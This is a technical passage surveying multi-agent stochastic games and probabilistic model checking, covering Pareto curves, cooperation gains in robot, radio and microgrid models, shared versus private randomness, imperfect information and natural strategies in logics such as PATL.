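Even agents that work as a single team may have conflicting goals, such as safety and speed. For example, the earlier robot can hurry (success probability 0.8, destruction 0.1) or be cautious (success 0.5, no risk). With two attempts, it has four fixed plans.

| First attempt, then second | Arrives | Survives |
|---|---|---|
| Hurry, hurry | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Hurry, cautious | 0.85 | 0.90 |
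| Cautious, hurry | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Cautious, cautious | 0.75 | 1 |

The third plan is better than the first two on both counts. Neither of the last two is better than the other on both, and randomising between them gives every point on the line that joins them. This line is the Pareto curve, the set of results where doing better on one count means doing worse on the other. If the robot has to survive with probability at least 0.98, its best chance of arriving is 0.81, which it gets by starting cautiously and then hurrying with probability 0.4.

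For a single decision-maker, a model checker can find such curves by giving each goal a weight and maximising the weighted sum. Here the robot should hurry on the second attempt if arrival has more than a quarter of the weight. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2008) shows that a program can approximate the curve for several reachability goals in time polynomial in the size of the model and in 1/ε, where ε is the permitted error. The designer still has to choose a point on the curve.

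The problem is much harder when a coalition faces opponents. With several goals, the opponents may be unable to hold the coalition to the most it can guarantee, even in turn-based games. *Decidability Results for Multi-objective Stochastic Games* (Brenguier and Forejt, 2016) proves that an algorithm can decide whether a player can secure two given expected totals if the game is certain to end. *Approximating Values of Generalized-Reachability Stochastic Games* (2019) reports that, for more than two reachability goals, it was still unknown whether finitely many points always determine the Pareto curve.

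When each agent has several goals, one option is to choose an outcome in which no agent can change its strategy to do better on one goal without doing worse on another. *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* (2025) calls this a Pareto-Nash equilibrium and finds these equilibria by assigning positive weights to each agent's goals and solving the resulting single-objective game. Different weights can lead to different equilibria.

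### Ranking the goals

A designer who does not want to choose weights can rank the goals. The coalition first does as well as possible on the most important goal, then uses the second goal only to choose among the strategies that achieve this. If survival comes first, the robot is cautious twice and arrives with probability 0.75. If arrival comes first, it hurries on the second attempt. Ranking never gives up any of a higher goal to gain on a lower one, so a robot that puts survival first would refuse a one-in-a-million risk to its survival even if taking it made arrival certain.

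Chatterjee, Katoen and colleagues (2020) proved in *Stochastic Games with Lexicographic Reachability-Safety Objectives* that when goals are ranked in turn-based games, the best result the coalition can guarantee again equals the lowest result its opponents can hold it to. The coalition doesn't need to randomize, and it only has to remember which goals it has already met or missed. For a fixed number of goals, the problem is in NP ∩ coNP, as it is for one goal.

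The algorithm by Chatterjee and colleagues solves one goal at a time and removes every action that is not optimal for it. It also adds a reachability condition, because removing actions is not enough to prevent endless loops. In one of their examples, the coalition's first priority is to reach a target and its second is to avoid some unsafe states. It can reach the target with probability 1/2, or return to an earlier state from which it has the same chance. Returning looks optimal for the first goal and is safe, so without the added condition the coalition could keep returning forever and never reach the target.

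### Goals that must be certain or merely possible

*Solving Qualitative Multi-Objective Stochastic Games* (Graf, Lin and Majumdar, 2026) studies turn-based games in which each goal must hold either with probability 1 or with a probability above 0, so exact probabilities are not needed.

If each goal is certain to be achieved, then all of them are certain to be achieved together. But when each goal only has to be possible, achieving all of them together may be impossible. For example, a robot that can reach either of two rooms, but never both, can make reaching each room possible by tossing a coin to choose between them. Graf and colleagues use the same idea more generally. If a player has a separate strategy for each goal, picking one of those strategies at random makes each goal possible.

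If the requirement joins such goals using only "and" or only "or", one side always has a winning strategy, and it is PSPACE-complete to decide which side has it. The same is true when the requirement mixes "and" with "or", as long as all the goals have to be certain or all have to be possible. If the requirement mixes both connectives and both kinds of goal, it can happen that neither side has a winning strategy.

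In a small example based on theirs, a robot can leave a building by a side door or enter a corridor, where a guard sends it to room A or room B. The robot wins if it is certain to end in A, or if the side door and B both have positive probability. Neither player has a strategy that always wins. If the robot always takes the corridor, the guard can sometimes send it to B, and if the robot sometimes uses the side door, the guard can always choose A. If the guard always chooses A, the robot can always take the corridor, and if the guard sometimes chooses B, the robot can choose randomly between the two routes. Random choices settled the matching game, but they don't settle this one because the requirement is about the probabilities themselves.

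Deciding whether a player can win under such mixed requirements is NEXPTIME-hard. If the goals that only need to be possible are all reachability goals, the problem is NEXPTIME-complete, and a winning player only has to remember which states the play has visited. If those goals also include safety goals, it is not known whether the problem is decidable.

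## How much does cooperation raise the chance of meeting goals?

For a given game, a model checker can compute what each agent can guarantee alone, what the agents get at an equilibrium, and the most they could get as a single team. Each value is at least as high as the one before it, provided that all agents see the full state and coalition members can randomise together. The gaps between the values vary by game, and in some games all three are equal.

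### What holds in every game

Adding an agent to a coalition never lowers the probability of reaching a goal that the coalition can guarantee. If a coalition can guarantee at least 0.6 whatever the other agents do, it can still do so after one of them joins, because the old members can keep their strategies and the newcomer can do whatever it would have done as an opponent. The guaranteed probability often rises, because the newcomer can now choose moves that help. *Automated Game-theoretic Verification for Probabilistic Systems* (Parker, 2012) gives a small game in which one player can guarantee reaching the target with probability 1/4 but not 1/3, while two players together can guarantee 1/3.

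If an agent could guarantee 0.6 but got only 0.5 at a Nash equilibrium, it would gain by switching to the strategy behind the guarantee, which the definition of an equilibrium rules out. Each agent's equilibrium result is therefore at least its guaranteed value, or at most ε below it in an ε-equilibrium. A team of all the agents could in turn copy the equilibrium strategies, so its best total is at least the equilibrium total. If vᵢ is agent i's guaranteed value, uᵢ its equilibrium result and W the team's best total, then

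v₁ + … + vₙ ≤ u₁ + … + uₙ ≤ W

For costs, the inequalities point the other way. Three games from earlier sections show how much the gaps can vary.

| Game | Sum of guaranteed values | Largest equilibrium sum | Best total as one team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 6 | 15 | 15 |
| Two cars at a crossing | −19.85 | 0 | 0 |
| Three investors, f = 2 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

The agents in the first two games can reach the best total without giving up their own interests, but the investors cannot. The cars also have an equilibrium that brings no gain, in which both randomise and each gets −9.93, the same value that a car can guarantee against a hostile driver.

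The ordering does not guarantee that every agent gains from teamwork, since the team's best plan may require one member to give way. It also does not apply when some agents form a coalition that then plays an equilibrium against the rest. In a radio protocol with three users, for example, Kwiatkowska and colleagues found that the users sent all their packets faster when each acted independently than when two formed a coalition.

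Adding an agent to a coalition is also different from adding one to the system. In another radio model, each transmission succeeds with probability 0.95 if one user sends, 0.75 if two send at once and 0.5 if three do. With one time slot left and everyone sending, the expected number of messages delivered is 0.95 with one user, 1.5 with two and 1.5 with three. The third user adds nothing to the total and lowers each of the other two users' chance of success from 0.75 to 0.5.

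### Two robots crossing a grid

Kwiatkowska and colleagues place two robots in opposite corners of a square grid, each trying to reach the corner where the other starts. At every step, a robot picks one of the directions that lead towards its goal. With probability 0.25, an obstacle deflects it into a neighbouring direction, so a robot heading north-west may go north or west instead. The robots crash if they are in the same cell at the same time.

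With no deadline, robot 1 has the following chances of arriving without a crash.

| Side of the grid | Guaranteed against a hostile robot 2 | At the best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9116 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.9392 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.9581 | 1 |

Cooperation removes all risk of failure on these grids, but that risk was only 9% on the smallest and 4% on the largest. On a larger grid, robot 1 has more room to avoid a robot that is trying to hit it. The guaranteed values are also high because the model lets even a hostile robot 2 move only towards its own goal. It cannot turn back to chase robot 1 or park in its way, as it could in the row of three cells.

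With a deadline of two steps on a three-by-three grid, only the diagonal is short enough, and it takes both robots through the middle cell on the first step. If both try it, robot 1 reaches its goal only if it stays on the diagonal for both steps and an obstacle deflects robot 2 on the first. The probability of this is 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.14. A hostile robot 2 could do nothing worse than head for the middle too, so 0.14 is both the probability robot 1 can guarantee and its probability at equilibrium.

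If robot 2 moved along the edge instead, robot 1 would arrive with probability 0.75 × 0.875 × 0.75, or about 0.49. Robot 2 would arrive with probability about 0.02, since an obstacle may push it into the middle. The sum of the two probabilities would rise from 0.28 to about 0.52. If a coin toss decided which robot gave way, each would arrive with probability 0.26, almost double the 0.14 at the equilibrium. But the robot that lost the toss could raise its chance from 0.02 to 0.14 by ignoring the result, so the plan works only if something commits the robots to following it.

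With a few more steps, the robots can partly solve this problem by themselves. On grids with an odd side, both diagonals still lead to the middle cell at the same moment, so each robot does better by choosing the route the other doesn't take. In the best equilibrium, one robot therefore takes the diagonal and the other makes a detour. This gives them unequal chances, though they can swap roles. Given enough time, they can avoid each other and their chances become equal. Kwiatkowska and colleagues had seen the same pattern in 2018 with obstacles that deflected a robot only 10% of the time.

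To measure the benefit of cooperation, the 2020 study fixes the first agent's best strategy against a hostile partner and computes the worst and best results the partner can get against it. In every case study, at least one agent did better at the equilibrium, and in all but one, neither did worse. In that exception, the gains were much larger than the losses. The first agent never falls below its guaranteed value at the equilibrium, but the partner can do worse there, because a rigidly cautious agent is sometimes easy to exploit.

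### Sharing a channel

In the 2018 version of the channel-sharing model, two users each have enough energy for five transmissions. A transmission succeeds with probability 0.9 if the user sends alone and 0.75 if both send at once. Each user wants to deliver as many messages as possible within k time slots.

This model is simple enough to solve by hand. Five transmissions without interference deliver 4.5 messages on average, and each collision lowers a user's average by 0.15. With five slots, both users have to send in every slot, so all five transmissions collide. Each additional slot lets them avoid one more collision, until ten slots, when they can avoid collisions entirely. A hostile partner would spread its five transmissions at random over the k slots and collide with each of the user's transmissions with probability 5/k. The user's best defence is to choose its own slots at random too.

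| Slots (k) | Guaranteed messages per user | Messages per user at the best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 7 | 3.96 | 4.05 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 4.50 |
| 20 | 4.31 | 4.50 |

The gain from cooperation is largest with ten slots, at about 9%. With five slots the users have no time to take turns, and with many slots a hostile partner seldom causes a collision. Cooperation matters more if a user needs all five messages to get through. The probability of that is 0.9⁵, or 0.59, if no transmission collides and 0.75⁵, or 0.24, if every transmission does.

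Cooperation can also break down midway. In the radio protocol where failed senders wait for a random time, two users with a deadline first let one of them send alone. If that attempt fails, there may be too little time left to take turns, so both send at the same time because that is best for each of them. A longer deadline or a more reliable channel makes cooperation last longer.

In the phone power-control model, a phone that raises its power gains more than the other loses to interference, but if both raise it, both lose. The equilibrium with the largest total payoff therefore favours one phone, partly at the other's expense.

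### Three parties with their own interests

In the investment game, an agent outside a coalition can gain more than its members. When the pot is doubled (f = 2), three independent investors make nothing. If investors 2 and 3 form a coalition, they invest their combined €20, the pot grows to €40, and each of the three investors receives €13.33. The two allies make €3.33 each, while investor 1 makes €13.33 without contributing. Investor 1 would make only €10 if it joined them and all three invested everything.

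In the version with three monthly rounds, Kwiatkowska and colleagues give each investor €5 at the start. Independent investors invest nothing when f is 2 or less. At f = 3 they invest everything every month, which turns €5 into €135. When investors 2 and 3 are allied, investor 1 gains from their investments and has no reason to invest in the last month. But at some higher values of f, the allies hold back part of their money, which forces investor 1 to invest its own. Investor 1 then ends up with less than it would at a slightly lower f, and the allies end up with more.

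The same paper studies a protocol for sharing a secret among three agents, each of whom holds one share and needs the other two. In each round, every agent tosses a coin that lands heads with probability α and is supposed to send its share to the others if it gets heads. All three then reveal their coins. The protocol stops if everyone has received every share or if someone has cheated by holding back a share. Otherwise, a new round begins with new shares.

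Every agent wants to learn the secret and would prefer the others not to. Let an agent's payoff be u₃ if all three learn the secret, u₁ if it alone does and u₀ if nobody does. When the other two agents are honest, cheating pays if

(u₁α² + u₀(1 − α)²) / (α² + (1 − α)²) > u₃

The left side combines the payoff when both other coins show heads, so the cheating agent alone learns the secret, with the payoff when both show tails and nobody learns it. With payoffs of 2, 0 and 1 for u₁, u₀ and u₃, a cheating agent does better when α is above 0.5. The model checker found the same threshold. An agent free to cheat did so from that value upward, and below it all three agents learned the secret.

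If one of the honest agents is also unreliable, and sometimes sends or computes wrong values, an agent already benefits from cheating when α is 0.4 or higher. A designer can allow for this by choosing a lower α, but the protocol then takes longer. A round succeeds only if all three coins show heads, so honest agents need 1/α³ rounds on average, which is 8 for α = 0.5, about 16 for α = 0.4 and 37 for α = 0.3. Limiting the number of rounds also weakens cooperation. At α = 0.3, with honest agents present, the incentive to cheat shrinks and eventually disappears as the limit rises.

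### Selfish households in a microgrid

A microgrid is a neighbourhood that covers its electricity demand from local sources such as wind and solar power. It works well only if households don't all use power at once. In 2011 Hildmann and Saffre proposed a simple randomised protocol to prevent this, and in their simulations it lowered both peak demand and total cost as long as every household followed it. Chen and colleagues used PRISM-games to find out whether households had a reason to follow it.

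At each time step, a central manager contacts one household at random, which may have a job to run, such as a load of washing. The job lasts between one and four steps. Each job's cost per step equals the number of jobs currently running, so two simultaneous jobs cost 4 per step in total and three cost 9. The household starts its job if the cost is below an agreed limit of 1.5, and otherwise starts it only with an agreed probability.

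The model published on PRISM's *Microgrid Demand Side Management* page sets this probability to 0.8 and counts the new job toward the limit. A household can therefore start a job freely only when no other job is running. If it backs off, the model drops the job. The chance that a contacted household has a job ranges from 0.27 at night to 0.91 in the evening.

Chen and colleagues analysed three days of 16 steps each, for two to seven households. They measured how much value a household gets for its money. In a step with n jobs running, each household running a job receives a value of 1/n, so the households' values add up to 1 whenever any job is running.

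That sum explains why households are tempted to cheat. If a household starts a job while n others are running, it gains 1/(n + 1) in that step and the others together lose the same amount. A household that backs off gives this value to its neighbours and gets nothing in return. Starting the job also raises the total cost from n² to (n + 1)².

The researchers then let a coalition of households ignore the limit whenever it wanted, and computed the highest expected value per member that the coalition could guarantee. Single households and small coalitions could guarantee more per member than any larger coalition, including all the households together. Larger coalitions never guarantee less for a fixed objective, but here each coalition maximises the average value of its own members, and a small group can raise its average at the expense of the other households.

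The remedy was to let the manager cancel one job per step whenever the cost exceeded the limit. Cooperation among all the households then gave the best value per household, and small coalitions could no longer guarantee themselves more by deviating. According to PRISM, a household that deviated alone risked a considerably lower payoff.

The published model makes the manager a separate player outside the coalition, so the query assumes that the manager cancels whichever job hurts the deviating households most. A manager that cancelled jobs at random would probably deter them less. The analysis covers at most seven households, and the researchers did not test the scheme in a real neighbourhood.

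### Where cooperation gains little

Chen and colleagues also studied a network of three to five sensors that have to agree on the best of three targets, with qualities of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. A sensor can either examine a random target or compare its preferred target with another sensor's. A large coalition that planned its moves optimally agreed on the best target only slightly sooner than sensors following the original randomised rules. Losing control of a few sensors also did little harm, because the rest could still guarantee agreement quickly.

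The results were different when the sensors had to recover from a state in which all of them preferred the worst target. Larger coalitions recovered faster when the aim was to agree on the best target within ten steps with probability above 0.9. But when the aim was to agree on it with an expected energy use below 0.5 millijoules, a single sensor did better than any larger coalition. This limit counts only the energy used by the coalition's own members, so each new member adds to the total. Each communication uses 1 millijoule and each exploration uses 0.1.

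Cooperation can also come too late to help. In one of the 2020 case studies, service providers tell each other about customers who fail to pay. A customer who approaches several providers at once can get more unpaid services than one who approaches them in turn, because the providers have no time to warn each other. Harsher penalties for missed payments reduced the number of unpaid services.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues modelled a futures market in which two investors both earn less if they sell in the same month. The investors gained more from coordinating when they had more months to invest and when the market was less likely to bar them from investing. However, whether the players moved in turn or at the same time also made a large difference. Over three months, one investor acting against everybody else could guarantee a profit of 3.75 if the players moved in turn, and about 4.33 if they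 all chose at once and the others could not see when it would invest. An analyst who compared a turn-based model without cooperation to a concurrent model with it would therefore wrongly attribute some of this difference to cooperation.

All these numbers come from models in which every agent knows the exact state of the game. Nobody measured them on working robots, phones or power grids. Chen and colleagues call their sensor results upper bounds because the calculation assumes that the working sensors know which of the others are faulty and can adjust their behaviour.

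## What if partners cannot share random choices or see the whole state?

When a model checker such as PRISM-games merges a coalition into one player, the members can draw a joint action from one random source that their opponents cannot see, and every member knows the full current state. Real teams often lack both abilities. Two robots that lose radio contact, for example, have to make their random choices independently, and each knows only what its own sensors detect.

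### Two robots at a sliding door

Brice and colleagues illustrate the disadvantage of making random choices separately with an example in which two robots have to push an object past a sliding door. At each step, each robot pushes left or right, and an opponent opens one side of the door. The object gets through if both robots push towards the open side. If both push towards the closed side, nothing happens and they try again. If they push in opposite directions, the object breaks.

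Suppose the robots share a coin that the opponent cannot see. They toss it at every step and both push the way it lands, so the object never breaks. The object gets through with probability 1/2 at each step, so it eventually gets through with probability 1.

With separate coins, the four combinations of pushes are equally likely. Whichever side the opponent opens, the object gets through with probability 1/4, the robots try again with probability 1/4, and the object breaks with probability 1/2. Their chance v satisfies

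v = 1/4 + v/4

so v = 1/3.

Biased coins do not help. Suppose robot 1 pushes left with probability a and robot 2 with probability b. If the opponent always opens the left side, the robots succeed with probability 1/(1/a + 1/b − 1). If it always opens the right side, the same formula applies with 1 − a and 1 − b in place of a and b. Since 1/a + 1/(1 − a) is at least 4, and the same holds for b, the four fractions add up to at least 8. Therefore 1/a + 1/b or 1/(1 − a) + 1/(1 − b) is at least 4. By always opening the corresponding side, the opponent limits the robots' probability of success to at most 1/3.

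A team whose members make their random choices separately can never do better than one whose members make them together, so the PRISM-games result is only an upper limit for a team with separate choices. In the sliding door example, the result is three times what such a team can achieve.

The value 1/3 assumes, like every guaranteed value, that the coalition commits to its strategy first. If the opponent had to commit first, the robots could both push, at every step, towards the side it was more likely to open, and they would succeed with probability 1 without any coin. The order of commitment does not affect the value for a merged coalition, but it does here, so a user can no longer find the team's value by solving the problem from the opponent's side. Brice and colleagues use the lower value, which suits a system whose software an attacker could study.

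Events that both partners see can sometimes replace a shared coin, but only against an opponent that does not react to those events. In another of the paper's games, the opponent picks a or b, and two partners have a single attempt to win by both matching its letter. One partner can delay the attempt for a round, which lets both see the opponent's pick. If the opponent picks a with a fixed probability p, the partners can both copy its last pick and win with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is at least 1/2. Without memory, they can guarantee a win probability of only 1/4. An opponent free to change its behaviour could defeat the copying strategy by switching to the other letter.

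### What a little sharing is worth

In some games, a team whose members make their random choices separately takes longer to win but is almost as likely to succeed. *Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness* (Brice, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of two robots that wins if one of them gets through a guarded door. At each step, each robot crosses or hides, and the guard scans one of them. A robot that crosses alone gets through unless the guard is scanning it, in which case the team can try again. If both cross at once, they jam in the doorway and the team loses.

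With a shared coin to decide who crosses, the team wins with probability 1, after two steps on average. With separate coins, each robot can cross with a small probability ε at every step. The team then wins a given step with probability ε(1 − ε) and loses it with probability ε², so it eventually wins with probability 1 − ε. For ε = 0.01, the team wins with probability 0.99, but the game lasts 100 steps on average. The team cannot reach exactly 1, because the robots risk a jam if both might cross at the same step, and if only one might, the guard scans that one.

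Teammates may also share randomness in pairs. In *Dicey Games*, Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini (2026) consider a game in which three teammates and an opponent each say heads or tails at the same time. The team wins if all four say the same thing.

| What the team shares | Chance of winning it can guarantee |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/8 |
| One random source between two members | 1/4 |
| A separate source for each pair | about 0.278 |
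| One source for all three | 1/2 |

In the strategy for the third result, each pair of players sees a secret random number between 0 and 1, so each player sees two of the three numbers. A player says heads if both of its numbers are at least α, and tails otherwise. All three say heads if all the numbers are at least α, which has probability (1 − α)³. All three say tails if at least two numbers are below α, which has probability 3α² − 2α³. The two probabilities are equal when α³ − 3α + 1 = 0, which gives α ≈ 0.347 and a winning chance of 0.278 whatever the opponent says. The paper proves that no other strategy does better.

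Partners can also toss their coins before they separate. If the robots at the sliding door carry the same secret list of ten coin tosses, they fail in all ten steps with probability 1/1,024, so they succeed with probability above 0.999.

### Why separate draws are harder to analyse

A merged player can mix any two joint actions. At the sliding door, robots that randomize independently can both push left or both push right, but they cannot mix those two joint actions evenly. If the robots push left with probabilities a and b, they both push left with probability ab. The conditions for the best strategy therefore contain products of unknowns, so the linear program that solves a matrix game no longer applies.

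Brice and colleagues proved that the team at least does not need memory. If it can reach its goal with probability greater than some t, it can do so with strategies that depend only on the current state. This reduces the question to polynomial equations, as for a merged coalition.

Their proof that the problem is NP-hard starts with the NP-complete problem of finding k points in a network that are all linked to one another, and turns this into a game. Two robots each name a number from 1 to k and a point in the network, while the opponent picks a pair of numbers. If the robots' numbers don't match the opponent's pair, everyone plays again. If they do match, the robots win by having named the same point for the same number, or linked points for different numbers. Otherwise they lose.

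Robots that know k such points can number them in advance, each draw a number at random and win with probability 1. If no such points exist, they cannot win with probability above 3/4. With a shared random source, the robots could easily win in any network with at least one link by drawing both numbers together and naming the two ends of that link, or the same point twice if the numbers were equal. When they draw separately, each robot's answer must fit every answer the other might give.

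The next table compares the difficulty of four questions about reaching a goal.

| Can the team reach its goal … | Shared randomness | Private randomness |
|---|---|---|
| on every possible run? | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| with probability 1? | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| with probability as close to 1 as desired? | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| with probability above t? | no polynomial method known | NP-hard |

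De Alfaro and Faella proved the result for probability 1 in 2003, and *Limit-sure Winning in Team Games without Shared Randomness* proved it for probabilities close to 1 in October 2026. Randomness does not matter if the team wants to stay safe with certainty. Any action that a safe random strategy might pick is itself safe, so the team can fix one in advance.

### A logic that separates the two cases

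Brice and colleagues propose Individually Randomised ATL (IRATL), which adds two marks to the coalition operator. One is *sh* or *ind*, for shared or individual randomness. The other is the required degree of success, which can be *sure*, *almost* (probability 1), *limit* (as close to 1 as desired) or a numerical bound. Both of these formulas hold at the sliding door:

- ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩(sh, almost) F through
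- ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩(ind, >0.3) F through

Checking IRATL formulas without numerical bounds is complete for P^NP (also written Δ₂ᴾ), the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time if it can call a solver for NP problems as often as it needs. With numerical bounds, some cases remain open, such as checking whether a team can stay safe forever with probability above t. For a merged coalition, an algorithm can decide this case by determining what the opponents can achieve, but this method fails when the order of commitment matters.

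According to Brice and colleagues, the original definition of the older logic PATL lets each member of a coalition randomise separately, but the proofs assume joint draws, perhaps by accident. Later papers have the same mismatch. Under the original definition, ⟨⟨1,2⟩⟩ P≥0.5 [F through] is false at the sliding door, but the published algorithm would return true. The problem does not arise in turn-based games, where only one agent moves at a time.

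### How large is the loss in test games?

Brice and colleagues also wrote a solver and compared it with PRISM-games, which computed the values for teams with shared randomness. In the pursuit games, the team members must meet at one point of a network before a pursuer catches any of them. In the windy grid, two robots must reach their targets without colliding while the opponent controls the wind. In the radio game, two sensors send packets while an opponent jams one channel at a time.

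| Game | Team members | States | Private randomness | Shared randomness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursuit | 2 | 27 | 0.290 | 0.500 |
| Pursuit | 2 | 125 | 0.348 | about 1 |
| Pursuit | 3 | 256 | 0.075 | 0.750 |
| Pursuit | 3 | 1,296 | 0.173 | about 1 |
| Windy grid | 2 | 16 | 0.293 | 0.324 |
| Radio, two channels | 2 | 5 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The pursuit team loses most because its members have to arrive at the same place at the same time without being predictable. The sensors lose nothing because they can take turns, each picking a channel at random without needing to know the other's choice. Both packets get through with probability 1/2 × 1/2.

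When given the whole game as one set of polynomial conditions, a solver could not solve any of the games with private randomness within the ten-minute limit. Value iteration with a fast numerical optimiser for each state finished every game in under 11 seconds. PRISM-games took at most 7.3 seconds on the easier versions with shared randomness. The optimiser can get stuck on a strategy that is only locally best, so its results are lower bounds. On the smallest windy grid it found 0.274, while the slower exact method found 0.293.

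The method also has no guaranteed stopping rule. At the sliding door, the estimates from below begin with 0, 0.25, 0.313 and 0.328 and converge to 1/3. An upper estimate that starts at 1 stays at 1, as in the snowball fight.

The solver checked whether the partners could win with probability 1 in seven pursuit games with up to 1,728 states. It took at most 1.6 times as long with private randomness as with shared randomness. The answers were the same in all seven games, so these tests include no case where the partners need shared randomness to win with probability 1.

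### Agents that cannot tell some states apart

An agent has imperfect information if some states look the same to it. Its strategy must then be *uniform*, meaning it makes the same choice, or uses the same probabilities, in all states it cannot tell apart. Suppose a robot has to turn left at one junction and right at the next, the two look identical, and a wrong turn traps it. Without memory or randomness, it chooses the same turn at both junctions and always fails. If it turns left with probability p at each junction, it succeeds with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. With one bit of memory to record whether it has already turned, it succeeds with probability 1.

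A robot that could see which junction it was at would not need the extra bit of memory. More generally, *The Impact of Strategies and Information in Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) notes that agents that see the full state can achieve no more in ATL with memory than without it. The formula p(1 − p) is again a product of unknowns, this time because one robot has to use the same probabilities twice. At the sliding door, the product arises because two robots draw separately.

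Ordinary value iteration also does not work for uniform strategies, because it picks the best action in each state independently. Whether the robot should turn left at the first junction depends on what that choice commits it to at the second.

A definition of ability must also specify what the agents need to know. Suppose a key lies in one of two identical boxes, and a robot may open only one. If the key is in the left box, the robot can get it under the *objective* reading of ability, because the strategy "open the left box" works. Under the *subjective* reading it cannot, because its strategy must also work if the key is in the right box, which the robot cannot rule out. *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight* (Kurpiewski, Michalczyk and colleagues, 2025) defines PATL for both readings and applies it to Perun, a suborbital rocket that must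 not come down in prohibited areas. The subjective reading is the cautious choice for a system's own controllers, but the objective reading is safer for an attacker, who might guess right.

### Why full memory makes the problem undecidable

An agent that remembers everything can base its actions on its whole sequence of observations. Suppose a robot is equally likely to be in room A or room B, and its sensor identifies the right room 80% of the time. After one, two and three readings of "A", the probability that it is in room A is 0.8, 0.94 and 0.985. This probability can take infinitely many values, and the best action may differ for each, so no finite table of states and actions covers them all.

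This alone would not make the problem unsolvable, but researchers have built models in which an agent's sequence of actions encodes the run of an arbitrary computer program. An algorithm that could always decide whether the agent can exceed a given probability could also decide whether any given program ever stops, which is impossible. Belardinelli, Jamroga and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Abilities of Forgetful Agents in Stochastic Environments*, point out that model checking in this setting is undecidable even for a single agent. With several agents, it is undecidable even if nothing in the model is random. Each agent then has to allow for what its partners may have seen and what they think it has seen.

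A deadline makes the problem decidable, because only finitely many observation sequences are possible before it. The number of sequences still grows exponentially with the deadline.

### What limited memory makes possible

Memoryless strategies without randomness are finite in number, so a computer can in principle try them all. *I Would If I Could* (2026) describes the standard algorithm for ATL, which guesses a uniform strategy for the coalition, deletes every transition that the strategy would never use, and checks whether the goal holds on all the remaining runs. Belardinelli and colleagues extend this to PATL. Once the coalition's strategy is fixed, they merge the opponents into one player who sees everything, which gives a Markov decision process that existing methods can solve. Model checking PATL with these strategies is Δ₂ᴾ-complete, as it is for ATL.

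The hard part is guessing a strategy. A robot with 20 distinguishable observations and three actions has 3²⁰ deterministic memoryless strategies, or about 3.5 billion. If the robot may also randomise, it has infinitely many strategies, so the algorithm cannot guess one directly. Belardinelli and colleagues left open in 2023 whether this case is decidable, but later research has found that it is.

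These results measure difficulty relative to the size of a full list of states, but most models are written much more compactly. Ten agents with ten local states each take a few lines to describe but can produce 10¹⁰ combined states. For such compact models, earlier work classified model checking for ATL with imperfect information as NEXP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Multiagent Systems* (2026) re-examines that classification.

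A designer can allow strategies a fixed amount of memory, between none and unlimited. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (Berthon, Katoen and colleagues, 2026) represents each strategy as a small machine with a fixed number of memory states. This is more powerful than remembering the last k observations. In an example based on the paper's, a robot sees a blue or a red light, spends a random number of steps in a grey corridor, and must then choose the door of the same colour. Two memory states are enough to store the colour for as long as the robot is in the corridor. If the robot instead remembers only its last k observations, it may forget the colour, however large k is, because it may spend more than k steps there.

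A "no" answer under a memory limit means only that no strategy within the limit works. The user can raise the limit and try again, but no general procedure can determine when to stop, because it would also decide whether any strategy works without a limit, which is undecidable.

### Strategies that a person could follow

A limit on memory says little about whether people could carry out a strategy. *Natural strategies* are ordered lists of rules, each with a condition and an action, and the agent follows the first rule whose condition holds. Berthon, Katoen and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Strategic Ability in Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems*, brought them into PATL. Their example is electronic voting, where a voter can follow a list like this:

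1. If you have a ballot and have not scanned it, scan it.
2. If you have scanned it and not yet voted, enter your vote.
3. If you have entered it and not checked the signature, check the signature.
4. If the check failed, cancel the vote.
5. If the check succeeded, confirm it.
6. If you have voted and still have a receipt, shred it.
7. Otherwise, do nothing.

The size of a strategy is the number of symbols in its conditions, and the coalition operator limits that size to at most k. The conditions refer only to observable facts, so the strategies account for imperfect information. In the version with memory, a condition can describe a pattern in the past, such as "the coercer requested this vote and the voter has not voted since". A list of such conditions can be exponentially shorter than the equivalent machine with memory states.

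A small size limit k makes a claim about what agents can do stronger, but makes a guarantee against a threat weaker. The formula ⟨⟨voter⟩⟩ P≥0.9 with limit k, applied to checking the signature, is a stronger claim when k is small because it means that a simple routine is enough. Berthon and colleagues also require that no voter has a strategy within the limit for keeping a receipt with probability 0.5 or more, since a receipt could help someone buy or force votes. When k is small, this guarantee is weak because a voter with a more complicated plan might still succeed.

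The complexity of PATL under imperfect information depends on the strategies the coalition may use:

| Coalition's strategies | Complexity of checking PATL |
|---|---|
| Unlimited memory | undecidable |
| Memoryless, no randomness | Δ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Rule lists up to size k, no randomness | Δ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Rule lists up to size k, with randomness | at most exponential memory |

The two results for rule lists hold whether or not the conditions can refer to the past. If the goal can combine temporal operators freely, as in PATL*, the upper bounds rise to nondeterministic doubly exponential time for strategies without randomness and triply exponential memory for randomized strategies.

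*A Model Checker for Natural Strategic Ability* (2024) presents the first tool for natural strategies, though only for systems without probabilities. The tool generates and checks every rule list up to the size limit. For a fixed limit, the running time is polynomial in the size of the model, but *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (2026) identifies the search through the lists as the practical bottleneck. Ten possible conditions and three actions give 30 possible rules and 810,000 lists of four rules, so a coalition of two agents has about 656 billion pairs of lists.

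## What do richer strategy logics add, and what do they cost?

Each rPATL operator selects strategies for a coalition and uses them for a single claim. A user cannot name a strategy, require it to satisfy two claims, or compare its results with those of another strategy.

Suppose robot 1 chooses between two corridors while robot 2 decides whether to block the main one. The side corridor takes robot 1 to its goal with probability 0.9 whatever robot 2 does. The main corridor takes it there with probability 1 if robot 2 keeps clear and 0 if robot 2 blocks it. Both of these formulas are true:

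- ⟨⟨1⟩⟩ P≥0.9 [F goal₁], because of the side corridor
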